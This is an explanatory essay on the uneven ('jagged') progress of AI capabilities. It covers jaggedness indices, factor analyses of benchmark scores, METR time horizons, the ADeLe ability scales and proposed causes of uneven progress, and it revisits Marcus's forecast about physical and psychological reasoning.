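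The ten faculties are still too broad to compare Marcus's two abilities, theory of mind and intuitive physics. Theory of mind comes under social cognition, along with reading faces, cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. An AI that persuades people by making a large number of claims would do well on part of this faculty, however little it understood about its listeners. Intuitive physics is split between two faculties, with knowledge under memory and reasoning under problem solving. To compare the two abilities, researchers would have to report separate scores for the narrower abilities within each faculty.

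A low score on a composite faculty can also have several causes. A system might misjudge what Sam believes about her bag of popcorn because it cannot reason about beliefs, or because it forgot that the bag was transparent. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty, and scores on attention and memory might help show which explanation is right.

Burnell and colleagues profiled three hypothetical systems in their paper. They did not think existing benchmarks were good enough to profile real ones, and saw large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google's blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition, with $200,000 in prizes, to design tests for these four abilities and for executive functions. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. People would still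 have to take a new test before anyone could use it to place a system on the scale.

### An index of jaggedness

A profile shows where a system is strong or weak, but it doesn't say how jagged the system is overall. Morris and colleagues propose an index for this. They first express each score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the system is above or below the human average. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores vary.) If x is the system's score on a task, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, then:

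z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

They clip this number to between −C and C, where C might be 3. Without a limit, one task on which machines are vastly better than people could dominate the index.

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the system's clipped z-scores. If there are N tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄′ is their average, then:

J = √( Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ÷ N )

J is zero when the system is equally far above or below the human average on every task. J alone does not measure ability, because a system that is equally bad at every task also gets zero.

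Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two Gemini models and two tests. One is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest. The other is ARC-AGI-1, which they label visual reasoning, although it mostly tests the ability to infer rules.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
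| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| z-score, AIME | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z-score, ARC-AGI-1 | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the maths z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99, and the ARC z-score is (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8, or −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, which here is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests but improved much more on ARC, so its index is lower, at 0.91. Morris and colleagues conclude that Gemini became smoother as well as more capable.

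Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and it would be risky to treat it as a finding about Gemini because the two tests compare the models with very different people. The AIME participants are so good at maths that they are treated as experts, while the ARC figures come from online crowd-workers. Most adults would get hardly any AIME questions right, so against ordinary adults both Geminis would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in maths. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would still be smoother, but both would look considerably more jagged.

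The index also depends on the mix of tasks. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took nine maths tests, with a z-score of 1.99 on each, and only one ARC test, its index would drop from 1.50 to 0.90 without any change in the model. Jagged systems could therefore look smooth because many of the tests cover the same ability. A fixed list of dimensions, such as the ten faculties, would help, but someone would still have to choose the tests within each.

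Another difficulty is that tests have a maximum score. A perfect result is 2.50 standard deviations above the average on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A system that made no mistakes would therefore have an index of about 0.47, only because people's scores are distributed differently on the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum in maths, so its successor had far more room to improve on ARC, which explains part of the fall in the index.

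The ARC scores may also reflect training on ARC data. Gemini 3 Deep Think very probably had such training. If Gemini 3 Pro did too, its better score would make the profile smoother even if its ability to infer rules in other settings had changed much less.

### Human tests on machines

Even with a perfect sample of people, a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as it does in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues include the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in a word such as "red" printed in blue. People slow down because they can't help reading the word. A system passes if the conflict delays it by less than 90 milliseconds. But a program that doesn't read the word automatically could pass without being particularly good at naming things, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues use the task to measure. Strachan and colleagues had a similar worry about false-belief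 stories.

A more practical disagreement is whether to test models with tools. Morris and colleagues calculate z-scores by comparing a model without tools to people without tools, though they accept that tests of whole systems may better predict what users will experience. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people don't use the model alone. The drawback is that the score then depends partly on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

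Hendrycks and colleagues prohibit tools that would replace the ability being tested. For example, they forbid web searches when testing whether a model invents facts, but allow them for questions about current affairs. They regard many uses of tools as "capability contortions", in which a strength covers up a weakness. One example is putting an entire project into a model's working memory every time because the model can't remember it from last week. This works up to a point, but it takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

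So a chatbot that writes notes to itself and reads them in the next session might score zero for memory storage under one framework and reach a respectable percentile under another. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system remembers and test only how well it does. Their approach seems better for predicting whether the chatbot can do a job, provided the tests last long enough for a poor substitute for memory to fail. The stricter framework, which gives no credit for the notes, is more useful for finding out what the model itself still lacks.

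Finally, machines can do things that people can't. Hendrycks and colleagues give up to 3 points for generating images and short videos, including a video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. A well-educated adult, whose abilities define a score of 100 per cent, can imagine this scene but can't produce the video without tools, and so would lose a point. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the entry as a measure of whether a system can turn an idea into a picture.

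Burnell and colleagues mention other abilities that have no human equivalent, such as perceiving a scene with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Language models also take in text directly, without seeing the letters, and Burnell and colleagues suggest requiring an AGI to understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it. But there is no human average from which to calculate a z-score for lidar perception. Morris and colleagues warn that a profile made up only of human faculties may lead researchers to overlook abilities like these.

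## Whether one common factor underlies the scores

A capability profile is useful only if it contains more information than a single score, and there is a good statistical case that it adds little. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even those that seem to have little in common with it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for two of different kinds.

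If one number predicts most of a model's scores, AI progress may have only one important dimension, whether or not the same is true of human intelligence. Marcus's argument would then be much weaker, and predicting a single date for AGI would seem more reasonable.

### Reducing many scores to one

Researchers usually look for a common factor with principal-component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other, the points lie close to a straight line, and a model's position along that line summarises both scores with little loss. This position is the first component, and the distance from the line is the second.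 With twelve benchmarks, the analysis finds the direction in which the models differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on.

The usual result is the share of all variation that the first component explains. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation, r, then:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

When twelve benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 with one another, the first component explains about 81 per cent of the variation in their scores. That share also depends on the number of benchmarks. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain 25 per cent of the variation among four of them and 8 per cent among twelve.

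Factor analysis is similar, but it assumes that each score comes partly from a few hidden variables and partly from something specific to that benchmark. It sets the specific part aside, so its percentages often describe only the variation that benchmarks have in common. Neither method shows why the scores are correlated. The cause could be one underlying ability, shared training data, or companies working on all the tested skills at once.

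### From three factors to one

In the earliest study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors rather than one. These seemed to correspond to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, then found a dominant general factor in a much larger sample. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they used 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and the factor explained about 66 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of the ability to reason about unfamiliar material.

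*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes the abilities of about 100 models with a small number of dimensions. These dimensions were enough to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform on multi-step agent tasks from their results on benchmarks that involved no such tasks.

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out that Maimon and colleagues used a fairly permissive rule and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu used a stricter rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. In 96 model configurations that had taken the same 12 benchmarks, only one factor passed, and the first principal component explained 79.4 per cent of the variation.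 (A model counts more than once if it appears at several levels of reasoning effort.) *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent for a different data set, with up to three components larger than expected by chance. The human general factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer.

### A single scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the one-number idea to practical use. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, so they estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark:

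expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it should score 12 per cent.

The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. That is impressive for a formula that gives each model only one number, though Ho and colleagues say one number cannot fully describe a model. Epoch AI uses the same method, with updated data and a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks.

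The errors in these predictions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of software problems, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns with a principal-component analysis. The first component explained about half the variation, and the second was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agent tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

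The Visual Physics Comprehension Test was one of the benchmarks on which a higher score lowered a model's Claudiness, so physical reasoning varied somewhat separately from skill at agent tasks. This evidence is weak because the component was borderline and Burnham filled in many missing scores using those of similar models.

Burnham considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and companies do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models equally good at advanced maths.

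### Comparing old models with new ones

Scores on different tests correlate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the score expected from a model's release date. The date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor, and subtracting it reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports a similar analysis of a different leaderboard, adjusting for model size instead. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial common factor remains after either adjustment.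 Later models are better partly because companies found better methods, so the adjustments also remove some real progress.

Krakauer compared models from the same period instead, using four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
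| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor split when reasoning models arrived, because these models improved more at problems that need a long search than at recalling facts. The explanation is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also approaching the maximum, and when every model scores about 90 per cent, small chance differences strongly affect the correlation. Zhu's much larger sample, from July 2026, has an average correlation of 0.79, so there is little sign of a lasting split.

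A single factor still loses some information. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first with one factor and then with three. On the four benchmarks of paid professional work and agent tasks, using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The improvement was modest but larger than chance, and it also appeared on the other eight benchmarks. However, three factors did worse than one when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

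### Rising together without being level

Abilities could be perfectly correlated and still reach the human level at different times. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and a tester measures three of each model's abilities in human standard deviations, with zero as the human average. The last column assumes that each ability keeps improving at the same rate.

| Ability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Reaches the human average |
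|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | Year 2 |
| B | −3 | −2 | −1 | Year 4 |
| C | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | Year 7 |

All three abilities are perfectly correlated, and a single component explains all the variation. But B is always two units behind A and reaches the human average two years later. C improves at half the speed of A and B, so it falls further behind every year and reaches the human average five years after A. If the jaggedness index were calculated from A and B alone, it would be 1 for every model.

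Preparing the data for the analysis removes these gaps. Subtracting each ability's average turns B's scores into −1, 0 and 1, the same as A's, and dividing by the standard deviation does the same for C. The resulting scores show which models are better than others, but not how any of them compare with people. In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, the gap between A and B would become a difference in difficulty. Two tests that people find equally easy could have very different difficulties on that scale, because the scale is based only on models.

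A better model can be better at everything without its abilities reaching the human level together, so the statistical objection does not address the question Marcus raised. Some critics of factor analysis also overlook this. The ADeLe team, who have developed an alternative method, argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. The table shows that the two are compatible, since one component explains all the variation in scores and every model is jagged.

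Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests that psychologists use on people. People solved about 81 per cent of pattern puzzles shown as pictures, but 43 to 44 per cent of similar puzzles written as text. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. In another test, the player had to find tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly reopening boxes. People scored about 98 per cent when they could see a record of their moves, while several models with the same record scored close to zero on the hard picture version. The human samples were tiny, with nine people for the text puzzles and 11 for the boxes, but differences this large are unlikely to disappear in a bigger sample.

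The table assumes that progress has a natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Going from −3 to −2 might take much more work than going from −1 to 0, or much less. This makes it risky to use B's first three scores to predict when it will reach the human average, but it doesn't affect the order in which abilities have already reached that average.

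### The length of tasks in different domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, compared progress across several kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It used nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software to estimate models' 50 per cent time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional.

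| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use resembles ability B, which improves at a similar rate from a much lower level. A horizon 50 times shorter than another must double between five and six times to reach the same length. At four months per doubling, that takes just under two years, close to METR's own estimate of the delay. Self-driving resembles ability C. Its horizon takes 20 months to double, and in that time a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold.

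These estimates are rough. METR had no human completion times for several benchmarks and had to estimate them. The gap in computer use may also be partly due to tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of the failures examined on one of the benchmarks. Self-driving is a different system from the chatbots, so its slow progress, like the Go program's inability to read, is weak evidence about whether abilities rise together within one model. For video, METR could not estimate a meaningful horizon, because models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones.

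There is no comparably broad update. METR (2026) re-estimated its main series in January and again found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but that series consists mostly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. In September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still relied on the earlier comparison for other domains. In it, METR described AI as jagged relative to people and expected horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

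### Abilities missing from the data

A factor study can only find abilities that its benchmarks measure, and the benchmarks in these studies barely test the two abilities in Marcus's forecast. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had been tested on it. Ho and colleagues say that their collection leans towards maths and reasoning. So a high correlation among these tests is little evidence that a model which improves at maths will also get better at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, or what Mary knows about her crisps.

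Factor analysis can miss an ability even when there is a good test for it. As the ADeLe team explain, the method relies on differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. Suppose 50 models are tested on remembering a phone number from an earlier conversation, and they all score zero. Because the scores don't vary, the test adds nothing to any factor, although it reveals a serious weakness in every model. A factor study could miss GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage for this reason.

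Researchers also move on to harder benchmarks once most models get nearly everything right on the old ones, because those tests no longer distinguish between models. Burnham suspects that benchmarks get more attention if the best models do badly on them. Companies then train their models to do better on these well-known tests, which could make scores rise together even if the underlying abilities are largely unrelated.

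Krakauer also argues that language models are not independent in the way that people in a study are. Companies train them on overlapping internet text and design each model to improve on earlier ones. Two abilities could therefore improve together because the same web pages contain examples of both, even if the abilities rely on different mechanisms. The correlation would then be weak evidence about a third ability that those pages do not cover.

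### Scales that keep abilities apart

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which abilities to measure. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including one for reasoning about minds and social situations and one for reasoning about space and physical interactions. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that does not require the ability, to 5 or more. The story about Sally's marble might be rated 4 for reasoning about minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

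GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. To measure one ability, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other, and find the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time. For example, an open Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. A model's score doesn't depend on how other models perform, so an ability that every model lacks produces low scores for all of them instead of going undetected.

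The scales also help predict which questions a model will get wrong. If a question requires level 4 on an ability where the model reaches only level 2, the model will probably fail, even if its other abilities are strong. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict this from the ratings. On kinds of task it had not seen, it scored 0.81 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A language model trained to predict success from the wording of the questions scored 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings-based program fell to 0.75, but the alternatives fell much further.

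The 15 models in the study, none of them newer than early 2025, improved differently on different scales. Larger models mainly had more knowledge. Reasoning models were better at maths and logic and, more surprisingly, at questions about other people's minds. Small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model showed much of the same social improvement but had trouble with spatial and physical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that physical reasoning may require both a large model and step-by-step reasoning.

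If that is right, the abilities in Marcus's forecast respond to different kinds of improvement, and a single score would hide that difference. But the social scale rests on only about 300 questions, and most of the benchmarks required no social or physical reasoning. All the questions were in text, so they could not test physical reasoning from video or with real objects. The calculation also leaves out human scores, so comparing levels across scales does not show which ability is closer to the human average.

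## Why some abilities advance first, and whether the gaps will close

Researchers have proposed several causes of uneven progress: how much of an ability people have written down, whether a program can check the answers, what companies choose to work on, how much real-world practice costs, and how the models are built. The causes overlap, and none accounts for every case. The first cause is easiest to see in a very small model.

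### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch to solve it. The model had the same basic architecture as ChatGPT, but its training data contained no human language.

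Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a string of symbols. The first sixteen described the starting board, each later symbol identified the next tile to move, and a full stop marked the end. A conventional program solved a million randomly shuffled boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in these solutions.

It then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves as the conventional program. It can't have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from finished, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97 per cent.

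Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no starting boards this easy. In a sense it did contain a million nearly finished boards, since every solution passes through one just before it ends. But those boards were only implied by the long list of moves leading to them, and were never written out at the start of an example. A person would recognise the same position either way.

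Bhatia was most surprised that the model fails on easy boards while solving hard ones, since people learn the easy boards first. Testers could miss this kind of failure, because few would think to check whether a system that solves hard puzzles can recognise a finished one.

Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix the problem. Chatbots train on far more varied material, which also limits the comparison with them.

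### What people leave out of their writing

If models are reliable where they have plenty of examples, they should be good at abilities that people exercise in writing and worse at those that leave little trace. Mineault and colleagues make this argument in the August 2026 version of *Cognitive Dark Matter*. The title refers to mental processes that shape what people do but are hard to work out from the behaviour in ordinary training data. They list six areas:

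- metacognition, such as knowing what one can do and noticing that a plan is failing
- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the rules change
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a possibly new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning, including intuitive physics
- emotional intelligence

Their example of poor metacognition is a chess app. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled it with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. The app had already loaded chess software that could have caught the mistake. When the researchers pointed out the failures to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept using the same approach.

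Mineault and colleagues propose collecting three kinds of data. The first comes from large behavioural experiments. Researchers would fit mathematical models of how people plan, decide or reason about others to this data, and the hidden quantities in those models could help train AI. The second records how people work through a task, using their eye movements, mouse movements or what they say when thinking aloud. The third combines brain recordings with a record of what the person was doing. Large brain-imaging data sets of this kind mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well.

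They suggest about 500 hours of well-labelled recordings as a first milestone. Nobody yet knows how much brain data an AI would need, so they based the figure on the size of data sets that neuroscientists have found widely useful. Some studies have improved audio and video models by training them on brain activity, but it is unclear whether the method would work for the six areas on the list.

One of the six, cognitive flexibility, has already improved without such data. Mineault and colleagues cite the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that models lack it, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra finished nearly every level of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers accept that ordinary AI research might close the gaps before neuroscience makes much difference.

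The written record also doesn't explain the progress in mathematics. GPT-4 and GPT-5 must have had access to much the same textbooks, but on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 for mathematics and GPT-5 scored 10.

### Answers a program can check

Much of that improvement probably came from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method suits maths and code because a program can compare a maths answer with the solution or run the code.

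*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of these methods, describes two limits. Successes may be rare, and a model that fails all hundred attempts at a problem has no success to learn from. The check also usually captures only a narrow idea of quality, so code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, says that perhaps the best predictor of where AI will improve fastest is feedback density, meaning how much information a system gets about whether it is succeeding. In a July episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he contrasts coding with two real businesses that the company Andon Labs has put AI in charge of. The AI running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The AI running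 a shop in San Francisco handles daily operations but does hardly any long-term planning, where a bad decision may take months to show. Both businesses were losing money, although many new cafés run by people also fail.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) turns this idea into predictions about jobs. It uses a language model to score 17,951 tasks from a US occupational database on how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning in software. A task scores higher the easier its results are to check, the easier it is to simulate, and the more frequent the feedback. Data entry scores highest, at 76 out of 100.

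This score is best tested on jobs where it differs from earlier measures of which jobs AI affects. Operating a power plant scores high because its outcomes are clear and software can simulate it, although it involves little text. Musicians and chief executives score low, although earlier measures rated their work as highly exposed to language models. If checkable answers drive progress, AI should improve faster at running power plants than at music. Two other language models gave very similar scores, but that shows only that the scores are consistent across models. Testing whether they are right will require seeing which jobs AI learns to do.

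Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, because some abilities that have them still lag. A program can easily check a finished jigsaw, but in July 2026 the screenwriter John August (2026) found that leading models were terrible at jigsaw puzzles. His test was informal, and the models may have failed because they process images poorly. Even when checkable answers make it possible to train a model on a task, a company still has to do that training.

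Other abilities have improved without such easy checks. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40 per cent of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time. The graders in the later test were AI models, which may have raised the model's score, but this is unlikely to explain the whole change.

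Practice on code and maths may also improve abilities that no program can check. Wiblin considers the size of this spillover one of the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI, and says that if companies have measured it, they haven't published the results. If the spillover is large, more practice on maths and code would narrow the other gaps too, but if it is small, models could become extraordinary at programming while remaining mediocre at management. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may make models more jagged, but they propose this as a question to investigate and haven't measured it.

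### What companies measure and sell

Wiblin says AI companies have put more work into coding than into any other skill. Coding responds well to training, programmers are expensive, so there is a large market for AI that can replace some of their work, and the companies want AI to speed up their own research.

The tests that companies publish show a similar bias. Mineault and colleagues collected 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had a language model sort them by the most advanced kind of ability each tests. Nearly all fell in a middle tier that includes planning and logical reasoning. Very few tested flexibility, social reasoning or emotions. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a test of helping customers.

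This finding is partly circular, because the top tier consists of abilities that an earlier survey had labelled "rarely explored" in AI, and we would expect companies to rarely test those. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence that measurement matters. It was one of the few tests from that tier that companies reported, and the best scores rose to about 90 per cent in little over a year.

But a well-known target and plenty of money are sometimes not enough. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. Marcus gave an older example in his 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Toward a Hybrid of Deep Learning and Symbolic AI*. DeepMind had recently lost $530 million in a year, and had applied the kinds of techniques that worked for Go to language, with much less success. Machines learned to read well only after researchers adopted a different method.

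### The price of practice in the real world

Physical skills should improve more slowly than skills that AI can practise in software. A program can attempt thousands of coding problems at once and restart each one instantly, but a robot that drops a cup has to pick it up before trying again, and the cup may have broken.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that 43.9 per cent of the tasks they scored require substantial physical work. Construction jobs average 7.6 out of 100 on their index, compared with 56.1 for computing and mathematical jobs. They were asking only about practice in software, so they automatically gave every physical task a score of zero. The result shows how much paid work such practice can't reach, but not how expensive physical practice would be or how many trials a robot would need.

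Models may need fewer robot trials than one would think, since V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from videos and needed little robot footage to control an arm. The cost of trials also can't explain why models do badly at judging whether a filmed event is possible, because that task requires no robot.

The persuasion experiments showed that trials on people can also be easier to run than Marcus expected. But experimenting by text would do little to help a robot learn to lift an elderly patient without hurting them.

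### Learning that stops at release

A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it can use what a user tells it during a conversation but doesn't learn anything lasting from it. Mineault and colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in about a dozen hours and that people keep adapting all their lives. Models need retraining on huge data sets to take in new knowledge, and can lose old skills in the process.

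The lack of continual learning directly explains GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. It probably also contributes to AI's trouble running a shop, since a human manager would learn from every failed order. It explains the progress of coding agents less well. In the autumn of 2025, according to Wiblin, many people in the industry thought agents could not do significant jobs without continual learning or another big design change. Two months later, programmers were giving whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning. The best explanation he has found is that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning made each step less likely to go wrong.

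Mineault and colleagues found a sign that something is still missing. They compared the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time with the length it completes half the time. Suppose that three workers each complete one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, and that their success rates fall with length as the researchers estimate:

| Worker | Length of task completed half the time |
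|---|---|
| Has the same chance of failing in every hour | About 3 hours |
| Resembles AI models since GPT-4 | About 5 hours |
| Resembles the people in METR's data | About 25 hours |

Among people and models that can complete short tasks, people are much more likely to complete long ones too. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but this difference remained. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models make fewer mistakes but have not become much better at noticing and recovering from them.

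The human figure has another possible explanation. If some of the people METR tested could do nearly all the tasks and others could do hardly any, the group's success rate would also fall slowly as tasks got longer, even if nobody recovered from mistakes.

A model stops learning when its training ends. This limit applies to all of its abilities at once, so it can't by itself explain why one advances before another. It matters most for work that depends on recent experience, such as a job where the clients and procedures keep changing.

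### Marcus's forecast after seven years

These causes do not clearly favour either of the abilities in Marcus's forecast. *Cognitive Dark Matter* puts intuitive physics and reasoning about other people's thoughts in the same category. Marcus expected physical reasoning to come first because of the freedom to experiment on objects and because labelled data about objects is easier to get. The second reason turned out to matter less than it seemed in 2019, since language models learn mostly from unlabelled text.

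The table shows roughly when AI passed tests of each ability, and what it still failed.

| Kind of test | Physical reasoning | Psychological reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple written questions | GPT-4 (2023) got full marks for common sense | GPT-4 (2023) did as well as adults on most tests |
| Written questions that leave a fact unstated | Most chatbots failed the car-wash question in February 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) often mispredicted what Mary would do about the mouldy crisps |
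| Video | V-JEPA passed a test with simple scenes in 2025, but people were far ahead on harder ones | Researchers have mostly used written tests |
| Acting in the world | Robot arms moved unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts in 2025 | AI persuaded people better than elite debaters did in 2026 |

On written tests, physical and psychological reasoning advanced more or less together, and models often fail to use facts they already have in both. Outside those tests, psychological reasoning seems further ahead, at least when the AI has to influence people by text.

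Abilities have not advanced in the order Marcus suggested they might. A generous reading of his wording still fits, because machines have made "a lot of progress" on physical reasoning and are arguably not yet "really good" at psychological reasoning. But they have made at least as much progress on psychological reasoning. He was right, more broadly, that abilities would not all arrive at once.

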